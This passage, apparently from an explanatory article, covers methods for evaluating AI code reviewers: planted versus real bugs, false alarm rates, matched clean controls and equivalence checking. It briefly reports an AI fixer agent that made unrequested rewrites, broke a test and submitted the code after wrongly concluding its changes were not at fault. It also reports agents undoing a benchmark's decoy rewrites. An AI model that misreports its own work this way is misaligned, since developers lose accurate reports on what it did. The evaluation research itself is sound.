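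The choice of errors affected how well CriticGPT compared with human contractors. Raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on code with natural errors.

CriticGPT also compared better with ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural errors, where its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's. This was before the researchers added a search procedure that produced longer critiques. According to McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It was also more cautious and had received less training than ChatGPT. The measures differed too, because raters judged whether a critique mentioned the known bug when the bug was inserted, and whether it had missed anything serious when the errors were natural.

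Training on planted bugs still helped with natural ones. CriticGPT found more of the natural errors and made fewer false complaints than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training.

### What followed

OpenAI has since tested its reviewers on real code changes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier critic as built for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. Its successor can read a whole project and run code. People rated its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and the researchers measured what share of known issues it could find in OpenAI's own code. That share was smaller for code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than for code written by people.

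The real issues had their own selection problem. They came from an earlier review model's comments that people had confirmed, so a related model had already found all of them. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test includes only issues people have already identified and can't be used to judge whether new findings are right. They also report that code authors made changes after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which is good evidence that many comments were useful but doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

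Other researchers have found much lower detection rates on real defects than Mahmud did. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 584 known defects in open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. The best review agent they tested caught about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, caught 8.1%.

Two groups tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on real errors made by AI systems, which allows a more direct comparison. It missed 3.5% of the bugs in Mahmud's hardware modules. Shen and colleagues found that it accepted 51% of wrong Django patches at high effort and 78% at low effort. The tasks differed in many ways, including the language, the amount of surrounding code and the instructions, and some of the Django labels are open to dispute. But the hardware bugs had also failed their standard test, while nearly all of the wrong Django patches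 had passed theirs. Even when errors are real, readers can't tell much about how hard they are to catch without knowing how the evaluator collected them.

### When a ranking survives

Evaluators can reply that they rarely need the true detection rate. They usually want to know which of two reviewers is better, or whether an update has made a reviewer worse. Planted errors that are too easy may still be good enough for this, as long as every reviewer faces the same ones.

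This is right if the reviewers that do better on easy errors also do better on hard ones, because harder errors then lower everyone's score without changing the order, apart from chance. The set also has to be hard enough to separate the reviewers. On Mahmud's 42 shared designs, six of the twelve reviewers caught every mutant, and each of those six missed one to three real bugs. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only reviewer to catch all 42 real bugs, but it missed one mutant, so ranking by mutants would put it behind all six. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so mutants this easy can't be used to rank good reviewers.

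A larger set won't help if the reviewers have different strengths. Suppose reviewer A catches 95% of small slips, such as a wrong operator, and 30% of missed requirements, while reviewer B catches 85% of the slips and 50% of the missed requirements.

| Mix of errors | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted set: 90% slips, 10% overlooked requirements | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Real code: 40% slips, 60% overlooked requirements | 56% | 64% |

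Reviewer A catches more of the planted errors, but reviewer B catches more of the real ones. B is the better choice whenever slips make up less than two-thirds of the errors. Adding more planted errors in the same proportions would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion that A is better.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five models on 100 planted bugs and 50 real bug-fix pull requests. The models' ranking by F1 differed somewhat between the two sets. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first on both, scoring 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. Minimax M2.7 fell from second on planted bugs to last on real ones, while GPT-5.4 mini rose from last to third.

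That is weak evidence about planted errors themselves. The planted changes had a median of 5 lines and the real ones 117, so size alone could explain much of the drop. The researchers, whose work was part of a project that makes a review tool, used a program that labeled every changed or removed block in a bug fix as a bug, which could include harmless tidying. They don't say whether the models saw these fixes in reverse. If the models saw them as merged, the bugs were in lines being deleted, and a good reviewer would have had little to report. In their scoring, combining Haiku's findings with another model's also lowered the share of known bugs found, which shouldn't be possible when the combined list contains everything Haiku found.

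A ranking of reviewers is also unreliable if the planted errors are unusually easy or hard for one of them. They may be easier for a reviewer trained on similar errors, as OpenAI's CriticGPT was. They may be harder for a model if the evaluator kept only errors that model had missed, as Recchia and colleagues did with GPT-4.

Planted errors are better suited to catching regressions, where an evaluator compares a reviewer with its earlier version. Even easy errors are useful for this. If a reviewer used to catch all 50 and now misses eight, something has probably gone wrong, even if the errors are unrepresentative. The evaluator should first run the unchanged reviewer several times to see how much its results vary, and should include clean controls because flagging more code could mask a decline. A steady score is less informative, because the reviewer may have got worse at catching kinds of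 error that the set doesn't contain.

### Reporting each source separately

Mixing errors from different sources is sensible for most evaluations. Where possible, the evaluator should use the same base programs for more than one source, as Mahmud did with the 42 shared designs, so that differences between programs aren't mistaken for differences between errors.

The evaluator should report the number of errors from each source alongside the detection rate, and explain how they were chosen, including whether a test, a person or a model had already caught or missed them. If the evaluator also breaks the results down by kind of error, readers can reweight the results to match the mix of errors in their own code, as in the example of reviewers A and B.

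Mills's estimate improves in the same way. Suppose the 20 planted errors from the first example were 12 slips and 8 overlooked requirements:

| Kind of error | Planted | Planted errors found | Real errors found | Estimated real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Overlooked requirements | 8 | 4 | 30 | 60 |
| Both kinds pooled | 20 | 16 | 40 | 50 |

Estimating each kind separately gives 70 real errors instead of 50, so 30 remain unfound instead of 10. This still assumes that planted and real errors of the same kind are equally hard to find. The numbers are also small. If the team had found five of the eight planted requirement errors instead of four, it would have estimated 48 real requirement errors instead of 60. If it had found three, it would have estimated 80.

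## Correct code as a test for false alarms

A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, however carefully an evaluator breaks it down. The most informative comparison is between a program with a single error and the same program without the error.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, made this comparison with CrossAudit, a system in which one company's model reviews work by another company's model. The reviewer read each of 92 programs with a planted error, and each of the 92 originals, eight times. Dong counted a program as flagged if any of its eight readings produced an objection serious enough to block it.

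| Reviewer's verdicts | Flags the original | Passes the original |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the faulty version | 11 pairs | 79 pairs |
| Passes the faulty version | 0 pairs | 2 pairs |

The reviewer's detection rate was 90 out of 92 (98%) and its false alarm rate was 11 out of 92 (12%), so it was clearly responding to the planted changes. In 11 pairs it flagged both versions, so its verdict on the faulty one doesn't show that it noticed the error. In 79 pairs (86%) it flagged only the faulty version, so the difference must come from the planted change or from chance variation between readings.

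Dong later found that the automatic checks on these items hadn't established that the specification ruled out each planted change. The 98% therefore shows that the reviewer was sensitive to the edits, but not necessarily that it recognised violations of the specification. The same reviewer flagged only 33 of 110 programs in which a model had made accidental errors, although those programs solved different problems.

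### Why the control should be the same program

Suppose a reviewer can't recognise errors, but objects to 60% of complicated programs and 10% of simple ones. An evaluator tests it on a set of faulty programs, 80% of them complicated, and a separate set of correct programs, 20% of them complicated. The reviewer flags 50% of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones, which looks like moderate skill. If the evaluator instead tests it on the faulty programs and a corrected version of each, the reviewer flags 50% of both.

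This imbalance is easy to create by accident, because complicated code tends to contain more errors. A collection of real bugs is therefore likely to over-represent complicated programs, while correct code collected elsewhere may not.

Matching takes more thought when the reviewer sees a change to a project instead of a whole program. If the change only replaces 400 with 200 in an existing leap-year function, removing the error leaves an empty change, which any reviewer would pass. The evaluator can avoid this by putting the error inside a larger change, such as a pull request that adds the leap-year function to a calendar module. The control is then the same pull request with 400 in place of 200.

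A reviewer may raise fewer false alarms on matched controls than it would in daily use. Evaluators choose base programs with clear specifications and check them thoroughly, so these programs are probably tidier than most working code.

### Ordinary accepted changes

An evaluator can estimate how many needless objections a team would have to deal with by adding a separate sample of changes that the team's developers have already accepted. These include the vague descriptions, unrelated edits and odd local conventions that base programs usually lack. The sample should be random, because these awkward changes are the main reason for using it. A comparison with single-error items should still use the matched false alarm rate, because the accepted changes differ from those items in more than the errors.

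The larger problem is that developers accept a lot of faulty code. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) says that Anthropic ran its Claude Mythos Preview model on 281 open-source projects, and the model reported 23,019 possible security flaws. Outside security firms examined 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. The 1,900 were probably not chosen at random, so the percentage may not hold for the rest. But the confirmed flaws alone average about six per project, and all of them were in code that somebody had accepted.

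Anthropic ran into the same problem when it tested how well models find logic bugs, which *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. The benchmark contained 21 known bugs from four projects, including the database engine SQLite. A model received the source code from before the fix and got credit for a bug if it supplied an input on which the fixed and unfixed versions behaved differently.

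The models also found 316 distinct bugs that weren't on the list, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. Treating every finding outside the list as a false alarm would have counted all 316 against the models. Anthropic said that 189 had already been fixed or were known to the projects' maintainers, which is good evidence that they are real. The main evidence for the other 127, which Anthropic was reporting to maintainers, is the verdict of a language model that checked the findings. The 316 came from many runs, so a single review would have produced far fewer.

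These unlisted bugs affect matched controls too. The obvious control for a real bug is the version where developers fixed it, but the fix removes only that bug. Suppose both versions contain another bug, and the reviewer reports it each time. The evaluator will record a detection on the faulty version and a false alarm on the fixed one, and both records may be wrong. The pair adds nothing to the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate, even if the reviewer also noticed the listed bug. Unlisted bugs that a reviewer reports therefore make the false alarm rate too high and tend to shrink the gap, so a large gap is still good evidence of skill.

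### What a false alarm costs

When people review code, somebody has to take the time to read and dismiss each false alarm. A false alarm can also damage the code when an AI agent acts on every comment.

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment with three agents. One wrote a patch for a software problem, another reviewed it, and a third, the fixer, changed the code in response to the review. The problems came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark based on real projects. To isolate the harm, Imbue used 15 tasks where the first agent's patch already passed every test, so further changes could only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

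The reviewer, an open-source agent called Vet, raised issues with eight of the 15 patches. In six cases it asked for more tests. In the other two it reported a logic error or a risk of runtime failure. Imbue describes these two reports as real issues or possible edge cases. After the fixer responded, one of the patches no longer passed all its tests.

In one case from Imbue's account, a harmless review comment led to damage. Claude Opus had correctly fixed how the web browser qutebrowser read colour values. The reviewer's only comment was a request for tests. The fixer, a Claude Sonnet model, wrote them but also rewrote the rounding arithmetic, which broke an existing test. It saw the failure, concluded that its own changes hadn't caused it, and submitted the code.

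The damage depended heavily on which model made the fixes and whether it saw the full review comments or short summaries. Across 64 trials on 16 tasks, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when it saw the full comments and 19 when it saw the summaries. Opus changed 11 and 9. In one task, the original patch passed 16 of 17 tests. After seeing the summary, Sonnet changed four lines of source code, and the patch still passed 16 tests. After seeing the full comments, it changed 113 lines in eight files, and the patch passed only 8. Sonnet's worst failures disappeared when Imbue told the fixer to make a change only if it was confident, or to skip anything it couldn't fix safely.

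One damaged patch out of eight is too small a sample to estimate a rate of damage. The experiment with 15 passing patches also can't show whether review was worthwhile overall, because their test scores couldn't improve. Elsewhere in the study, review led to a fix for a patch that had been failing one test, and the average score across tasks didn't change significantly.

It isn't clear that Vet's eight objections were false alarms. Where Vet objected that tests were missing, they were. Imbue considered the patches correct because they passed the benchmark's tests, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that in benchmarks built from open-source projects, the problem description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match.

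### When the reviewer is right about a clean item

Items that an evaluator builds from scratch can have faults that the evaluator never noticed. Dong found this in two studies of scientific work.

The first study tested whether a reviewer could check reported results. Dong started with 74 programs that had passed tests written by scientists. For each program, Dong assembled a small package containing the program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a short report. Each package had a faulty version, in which one or more of the files gave a wrong number, and a clean version, in which everything was supposed to agree.

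Before any model saw the 74 clean packages, Dong required each to pass a set of automatic consistency checks and to give the reported value when its program was run again. A short pilot still revealed a design fault. The report described a run that no file in the package performed, and the reviewer correctly objected. Dong added the missing script, required it to reproduce the log exactly, and discarded the pilot's results.

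In the main test, the reviewer still flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages. On reading each flag, Dong concluded that eight were right:

- In nine packages, the report said that the program had used the inputs in a particular file, when in fact the inputs were written into the command that called it. The reviewer flagged seven of the nine for this.
- In four packages, the results file described a value as having no unit although the program's documentation gave one. The reviewer flagged two of the four, including one of the seven above.

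The other four flags were wrong. They rested on faulty calculations or, in one case, on a syntax error that didn't exist.

An evaluator who hadn't read the flags would have reported a false alarm rate of 16%, and two-thirds of those alarms would have been the evaluator's own mistakes. AI models made all the judgements in Dong's studies, and Dong decided to sort these flags into right and wrong only after seeing the results. But anyone can confirm faults of this kind by opening the files, so the count of eight is fairly convincing.

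In the second study, the reviewer checked 280 tables of scientific data, each with a card explaining its columns. Half of the tables had a planted fault, such as mixed units or swapped columns. Here too, early versions of the items had unintended faults. In one dataset, the card and the file used different names for the same column. The data files were also outside the folder that CrossAudit was allowed to review, so the system sent the model a message that there was nothing to check. Dong corrected both problems before the main test.

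The reviewer then flagged 4 of the 140 clean tables, each time asking for fuller column descriptions on the same dataset's card. A second model, from the Claude family, flagged 67 of the same tables. In at least 48 of those cases, it made a claim that the file contradicted, such as giving the wrong number of rows or reporting a column as missing when it was there. Reading the flags confirmed that this model was unreliable, whereas reading the flags in the results study had shown that most of the other model's apparent mistakes weren't mistakes. The evaluator couldn't have distinguished these two situations from the totals alone.

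The wording of the task can also make a reviewer flag correct code. When Dong asked for a review of a single step but described the whole research problem, the reviewer flagged correct code for not solving the whole problem. Rewording the task cut the share of correct code it flagged from 68.7% to 36.0%.

### Checking a complaint by running the code

Dong also looked for hidden errors in ordinary programs that a reviewer had flagged. The reviewer had flagged 20 of 150 short Python functions, all of which had passed both the tests given with the problem and a much larger hidden set.

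For each one, a separate model without access to the reference solution or the hidden tests extracted any specific inputs mentioned in the reviewer's complaints. Dong then ran the flagged program and the reference solution on those inputs. The method is the same as finding a witness for a planted error, except that the reviewer supplies the input.

| Result | Flagged programs |
|---|---|
| Output differed from the reference on at least one input | 2 |
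| Output matched the reference on every input | 9 |
| The complaints gave no valid input to try | 9 |

Dong rightly doesn't call the first two programs faulty or the next nine correct. The reference solution might break the specification, or the specification might allow both outputs. A matching output doesn't disprove a complaint either, since the extracted input may not have been the one that mattered. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that most flags on well-tested code point to bugs the tests missed. The results study probably found something different because its items were different. Short functions with large test sets leave little room for undetected faults, while Dong had just built the packages of reports, logs and scripts, and nobody had used them yet.

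The nine complaints without a usable input are a problem for any evaluator. The simplest remedy is to ask reviewers to name an input and the output they expect whenever they claim code behaves wrongly. Some valid complaints, such as one about a missing test, will never have an input, so the evaluator has to assess those by reading.

### Correct code with weak tests

In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, Zhou (2026) tested reviewers with 65 planted defects and 69 changes that contained none. The pipeline analyses X-ray observations and writes new software tools when it needs them. Each tool goes through automatic checks, then an AI reviewer judges whether the code follows its instructions and whether its tests are adequate.

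The automatic checks stopped 18 of the planted defects. The pipeline's usual reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught 46 of the remaining 47. It also rejected 40 of the 69 defect-free changes, or 58%. A model that read the 46 correct rejections judged that the reviewer had named the planted defect in 44 of them, so the reviewer wasn't rejecting code at random.

Zhou tried eight models as the reviewer. Each caught from 31 to 46 of the 47 defects and rejected from 0 to 40 of the 69 controls. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most controls, with a combined 113 rejections. In all 113, the model said that the tests were inadequate, and in some it also objected to the code. Zhou found that most of the objections were about real weaknesses.

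So the controls contained no planted defects, but many did not meet the standard the reviewer had to apply. Weak tests counted as defects elsewhere in the benchmark, where nine of the 65 planted defects were tests that checked nothing. A reviewer told to reject inadequate tests has to decide how weak a test must be to count as inadequate, and the GPT models were stricter about this than Zhou was. They also sometimes gave different verdicts when they saw the same defect-free change again.

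The 58% still helps someone decide whether to use this reviewer in this pipeline, because every rejection, fair or not, uses up one of the tool-writing agent's attempts (five by default) and requires another review. In three of ten trials with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the tool, the agent ran out of attempts while the reviewer still had an objection, so the trial produced no tool. Zhou kept the strictest model despite this, which is reasonable if a defective tool could produce wrong scientific results for months. But the 58% is a poor estimate of how often the reviewer mistakes correct behaviour for incorrect behaviour. To measure that, the evaluator would have to give the controls better tests or tell the reviewer to judge only the code.

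### How often people reject accepted code

People also object to code that other people have accepted. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides a rare measurement of this. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). It asked them to review AI-written patches as they would real ones, and mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years before. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch.

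They approved only about 68% of the human patches, which means they asked for changes to about 15 of the 47.

The maintainers may have been stricter than usual because the projects' automatic checks weren't available and the underlying problems were old, so a patch that met the standards of its time might not meet current ones. But they may also have been more lenient, because METR told them the patches had passed tests and they might have recognised some that their project had accepted. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, the complaint behind most of Vet's flags and all 113 of the GPT models' false rejections. If the maintainers had considered missing tests, they might have approved even fewer patches.

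Most of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable. In METR's experiment, an objection to a patch's style counted as a rejection, but it wouldn't justify calling the patch incorrect.

METR used the 68% as a baseline for the AI patches. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's patches, METR reports the model's score as 50% of the human level. An evaluator of AI reviewers could get a similar baseline for ordinary accepted changes by asking experienced developers to review the same sample under the same instructions. A reviewer that rejects 30% of accepted changes would be about as strict as METR's maintainers, though it would look bad against a target of zero. The baseline doesn't apply to matched controls when the only question is whether the code breaks its specification. A reviewer can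 and should flag almost none of those controls. The best reviewer of Mahmud's hardware designs rejected only about 2% of correct modules.

### Reading every flag on a clean item

An evaluator should expect to find faults in the clean controls. The following procedure keeps those faults from distorting the results and stops the evaluator from explaining away a reviewer's real mistakes.

1. **Write the rules before the test.** State what the reviewer should flag, for example only behaviour that breaks the specification, or also inadequate tests. Then state what evidence will show that a clean item is faulty, and whether to repair such items or drop them. For behaviour, a good rule is to require a witness, as for a planted error.
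2. **Run a pilot.** Have a strict reviewer, preferably one that isn't part of the comparison, read the clean items. Correct whatever it rightly objects to, and discard the pilot's results.
3. **Read every flag on a clean item in the main test.** The person reading should not know which reviewer raised it. Where a complaint mentions an input, run the code on it.
4. **Sort the flags** as in the table below.
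5. **Correct every item with the same fault**, including those that no reviewer flagged, and make the same correction in the other versions of the matched set. After a repair, run all the reviewers again on those items.

| What the evaluator finds | What happens to the item | Does the flag count as a false alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| The item breaks the standard that the reviewer had to apply | Repair or drop it | No |
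| The complaint is true but outside that standard | Keep it | Yes, with a separate count |
| The complaint is wrong | Keep it | Yes |
| The evidence doesn't settle it | Keep it | Yes, with a separate count |

Counting unsettled flags as false alarms can overstate the reviewer's false alarm rate, but the separate count lets readers see how much the rate would fall if all of those flags were right. The evaluator should also check a random sample of the clean items that nobody flagged. Otherwise, the corrections can only improve a reviewer's score, as Shen and colleagues warned about their Django labels.

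If there are too many flags to read, the evaluator can read a random sample and report that they sampled. Grouping similar flags first can save a lot of work, since one flaw in the instructions or the test items may cause dozens of them.

The report should give the false alarm rate both before and after the corrections. For Dong's results study, the rate before the corrections is 12 out of 74, or 16%. Removing only the eight packages that the reviewer rightly flagged would leave 4 out of 66, or 6.1%. But the reviewer missed the same faults in up to four other packages, and keeping those would credit it for passing faulty items. Removing all four as well leaves 4 out of 62, or 6.5%. The difference is small here because the reviewer noticed most of the faults. If a reviewer missed more of them, removing only the flagged packages would understate its false alarm rate by more.

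## Building correct code that looks unusual

A reviewer can raise few false alarms on clean controls just because the code looks ordinary. Alternate implementations test how it handles unfamiliar but correct code, but only if the evaluator can show that each one is both unusual and correct.

Working programmers write such code too. In November 2023 Wakely (2023), in *libstdc++: Simplify year::is_leap()*, accepted a patch by Cassio Neri to the GNU C++ library. The library now tests for leap years like this:

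```
(y & (y % 25 == 0 ? 15 : 3)) == 0
```

If the year is divisible by 25, the `&` keeps its last four binary digits, so the line tests for divisibility by 16. Otherwise, the `&` keeps the last two, so the line tests for divisibility by 4. The leap-year alternate, `y % (16 if y % 25 == 0 else 4) == 0`, uses the same method. Neri chose it partly because testing for divisibility by 25 takes one fewer machine instruction than testing for divisibility by 100.

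### Degrees of unusualness

Correct code can look strange in several ways, and each exposes a different bad habit.

| What is unusual | Example | Habit it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Names and comments | `n` in place of `year`, no comments | Judging code by its labels |
| Order of the parts | `(y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0) and y % 4 == 0` | Comparing the text with a remembered version |
| Method | `y % (16 if y % 25 == 0 else 4) == 0` | Comparing the method with the expected one |
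| Apparent danger | A database query built by joining strings | Reacting to warning signs without checking for harm |

The second example, also from the GNU library, is a leap-year check that tests for divisibility by 100 first. Neri (2021) proposed it in *libstdc++: More efficient is_leap* because this order turned out to be faster, although it looks slower.

Renaming is the mildest change and the one researchers use most. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) found 28 publications that rewrote code with the aim of preserving its behaviour, and 25 of them renamed variables. But a reviewer can accept renamed code and still reject correct code whenever it uses an unusual method, so the evaluator should report a separate false alarm rate for each row of the table.

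Code that looks dangerous doesn't have to be rare. Here is an example in Python:

```
column = {"name": "name", "joined": "created_at"}[choice]
query = "SELECT * FROM users ORDER BY " + column
```

Joining text into a database query is a well-known way to let an attacker insert commands. This query is safe because `column` can only be one of two strings that the programmer wrote, and any other choice stops the program with an error. The specification should say that an unknown choice must raise an error, because otherwise a reviewer could fairly object to the crash.

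Test code can also be too unusual. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied 14 kinds of harmless rewrite to software projects and tested whether AI agents could still fix bugs in them. Some of the rewrites added decoys, pieces of unused code containing words from the bug report. When a project contained too many decoys, agents often noticed and restored the original files, so the researchers limited how far the decoys could spread. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a similar test for program repair, has a language model choose new variable names that a developer might use, so that a failure isn't just a reaction to odd-looking code.

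### Where alternates come from

Programming contests are a good source of unusual but correct code, because many people solve the same problem and a few of them use a rare method. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) searched a large contest archive for pairs of accepted solutions that used different algorithms, and found pairs for 7,623 problems. In 3,276 pairs, the two solutions took different general approaches, such as simulating a process step by step or building up the answer from smaller cases. But in 675 pairs, a closer classification found no difference in approach, technique or data structure. Accepted solutions have only passed the contest's tests, so the evaluator still has to check that they are correct.

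Independent authors can write alternative versions from the specification without seeing the base program. This is slow, but it helps the evaluator find and fix gaps in the specification before any reviewer sees the item. If two competent programmers write versions that give different outputs for the same valid input, the specification probably doesn't determine which output is correct.

Transformation tools are fast and repeatable but can be unreliable. Hort and colleagues took 39 supposedly harmless rewrites from four publications, applied them to C and C++ functions, and read up to 20 results for each. Of the 39 rewrites, 23 changed the code's behaviour. One moved a variable's declaration into the first of two loops that used it, so the variable no longer existed in the second. Of the other 16, only four worked on every function, and those four changed spacing, comments or unused code.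 The tools were therefore most reliable at producing the least interesting kinds of alternate. *Auto-SPT* (2025) has language models invent further rewrites and uses unit tests to check them.

Models can also write alternative versions directly, especially if the evaluator names the algorithm. In Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler's *The Invisible Lottery* (2026), three models received 120 requests for a named algorithm on standard programming tasks. They used it in 118 cases, and all 120 programs passed their tests. In the other two, GPT-5 replaced an obscure tree traversal with a common one.

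Vaguer requests work less well. When Jangra and Muresan gave models a description of an approach the models didn't normally take to a contest problem, their overlap with that approach rose from 15.4% to only 34.7%. Asking one model repeatedly for a solution unlike its previous ones worked better and produced about 70% of the variety found in the same number of human solutions.

### Showing that an alternate is unusual

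An alternate has to be unusual to the reviewer, and the evaluator's own taste is a poor guide to that. The simplest check is to collect perhaps 50 correct solutions to the specification, some from people and some from the models under test, and count how many use the alternate's method. The models' solutions show what the reviewers are likely to expect. They may also resemble each other, since Jangra and Muresan found that 24 models tended to favour whichever method was more popular with people.

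Distance is a finer measure. An embedding model turns each program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), which compares programmers' solutions with and without AI help, calculates each solution's average distance from the other solutions to the same question:

```
unusualness of a = average of (1 − cosine similarity of a and s)
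                   over all the other solutions s
```

A good alternate scores higher than nearly all of the collected solutions, and a good clean control scores low.

These distances only roughly indicate whether the method is different. Jangra and Muresan compared two automatic measures with the combined judgement of six language models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The embedding distance scored 0.709, and a comparison of how data and control flow through the programs scored 0.657. An evaluator can use distance to find candidates, but should then read them.

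The leap-year alternate is rare, but it has been in a public library since 2023, so a reviewer may have memorised it. Newly written alternates are safer, as are newly written base programs. Alternates should also be about as long as the clean control, because a longer program gives a reviewer more code to flag.

### Proving that it is correct

Evaluators usually check the alternate by running it and the base program on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. A faithful alternate will reproduce any error in the base program, so the evaluator has to establish first that the base program is correct.

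For the leap-year alternate, an exhaustive comparison takes a few lines of Python:

```
def base(y):      return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
def alternate(y): return y % (16 if y % 25 == 0 else 4) == 0

print([y for y in range(1601, 2001) if base(y) != alternate(y)])   # []
```

The empty list means the programs agree on all 400 years from 1601 to 2000. They also agree on all other years, because both programs' answers repeat every 400 years.

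Checking 400 consecutive years is enough only if the program's answers are known to repeat every 400 years. If the evaluator had mistakenly written 32 instead of 16, the program would agree with the base program on every year from 1201 to 1600 but reject 2000. Its answers would repeat only every 800 years. Neri's patch avoided relying on an argument about repetition by comparing the fast function with a slow but clear one for every year from −32767 to 32767, the full range of the library's year type.

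Most programs accept too many inputs to test them all, so evaluators compare programs on random inputs. If two programs differ on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent random inputs all miss the difference is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error that affects one year in 400, that chance is 8% with 1,000 inputs and 0.7% with 2,000. Random inputs can easily miss rarer differences, so the evaluator should add extreme cases by hand, such as an empty list or the largest permitted number. A *fuzzer* can help by automatically generating many varied inputs.

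A formal equivalence check covers every valid input. The evaluator translates both programs into logic and uses an automatic solver to look for a valid input that makes their outputs differ. The programs are equivalent if no such input exists, and if one does, the solver can usually supply it. This works well for short arithmetic functions, and chip designers do it routinely for circuits. Loops, memory and calls to other software make it much harder, and the solver may stop without an answer.

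People can also prove equivalence by hand, as Neri did in a comment above the GNU library's leap-year line. But the first formula in that comment tests years not divisible by 100 for divisibility by 16 instead of 4, which would make 2004 a non-leap year. The rest of the argument and the code are correct, but the mistake is a good reason to run the programs as well as reason about them.

### How often models' rewrites change behaviour

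These checks matter most when a model has written the alternate version. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to make 364 Python programs faster or simpler without changing their behavior, and to return a program unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely.

Dristi and Dwyer removed rewrites that timed out or failed to compile, which left 3,538. They compared each one with its original on 1,000 generated inputs if it was a whole program, or 2,000 if it was a single function. The inputs had to satisfy the problem's constraints, so a difference on invalid input wouldn't count.

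The share of rewrites that changed the program's output on at least one input ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Simplifying a program was about as likely to change its output as speeding it up.

The benchmarks' own tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites. If the other 2,605 rewrites all passed, an evaluator who relied on those tests would have accepted 2,807 rewrites, of which 7% were wrong. A careful reviewer would flag many of the wrong ones, and the evaluator would count those correct flags as false alarms. For a reviewer with an actual false alarm rate of 2%, they could raise the measured rate to several times that.

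All six models are now well behind the best, so newer models would probably do better. But the method counted a program returned unchanged as a success, so the failure rate among real rewrites may have been higher. It also counted any difference in output as a change in behaviour, even one that a specification might allow.

### When a complaint about correct code is fair

When Neri proposed an earlier form of the leap-year shortcut, Koning (2021), in *libstdc++: More efficient std::chrono::year::leap*, replied that it "seems correct but it is very confusing" and asked for a comment explaining it. This is a good way to review unusual but correct code, because Koning accepted the behaviour and made a separate, reasonable complaint about readability.

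Neri added a comment whose logic was wrong. Wakely (2021) corrected it in *libstdc++: Fix comment in chrono::year::is_leap()* on the day the comment entered the library. A reviewer who objected to the original comment would have been right, even though the code worked. This is another reason to remove comments from every version in a matched set.

A witness justifies a claim that code is wrong, but no witness can exist for behavior the specification leaves open. Suppose the specification requires customers to be sorted by surname, and two customers are called Smith. The base program keeps the Smiths in their original order and the alternate reverses them. A reviewer can fairly point out the ambiguity, but neither program is wrong. The evaluator can prevent the dispute by adding to the specification that customers with the same surname may appear in any order.

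Speed causes similar disputes because, as Narula and colleagues note, specifications rarely mention it. Their two stress tests required programs to calculate the 36th Fibonacci number within a second and to walk through a lopsided tree 2,000 levels deep. Of 2,775 programs that used simple recursion, 735 (26.5%) failed. A simple recursive Fibonacci program gets the right answer after about 48 million function calls, so calling it wrong is fair only if the specification sets a time limit. A recursive tree program, by contrast, may crash in Python at that depth, which is an error if the specification allows such trees. Some slow programs would need years to finish on a large input, which is no better than a crash, so the specification should also limit the input size.

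Rounding can make correct programs disagree. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A reviewer should reject an alternate for this difference only if the last digit matters, for example because the program then compares the total with 0.6. Other rounding errors are serious. The variance of 1,000,000,001, 1,000,000,002 and 1,000,000,003 is two-thirds, but a textbook formula that subtracts the square of the mean from the mean of the squares can't give an answer close to that. Both of those values are about 10^18, where standard double-precision numbers are 128 apart, so the result is always a multiple of 128. A reviewer is right to flag this formula even though it is algebraically correct. Stating a tolerance makes it possible to distinguish errors like this from harmless rounding differences.

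House style is a fair reason to flag code only if the evaluator has supplied the style rules and asked the reviewer to enforce them.

A short statement of the review's scope settles most of these disputes in advance:

```
Flag this code only if some valid input makes its output or side effects
break the specification. A crash on valid input counts, and so does
exceeding a time limit that the specification states. Numerical results
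may be off by up to one part in a billion. List any remarks about style,
clarity or speed separately. They do not affect the verdict.
```

Under this scope, Koning's complaint would go in the remarks, as would a warning that the database query is safe now but could become dangerous if somebody later changed how `column` is chosen.

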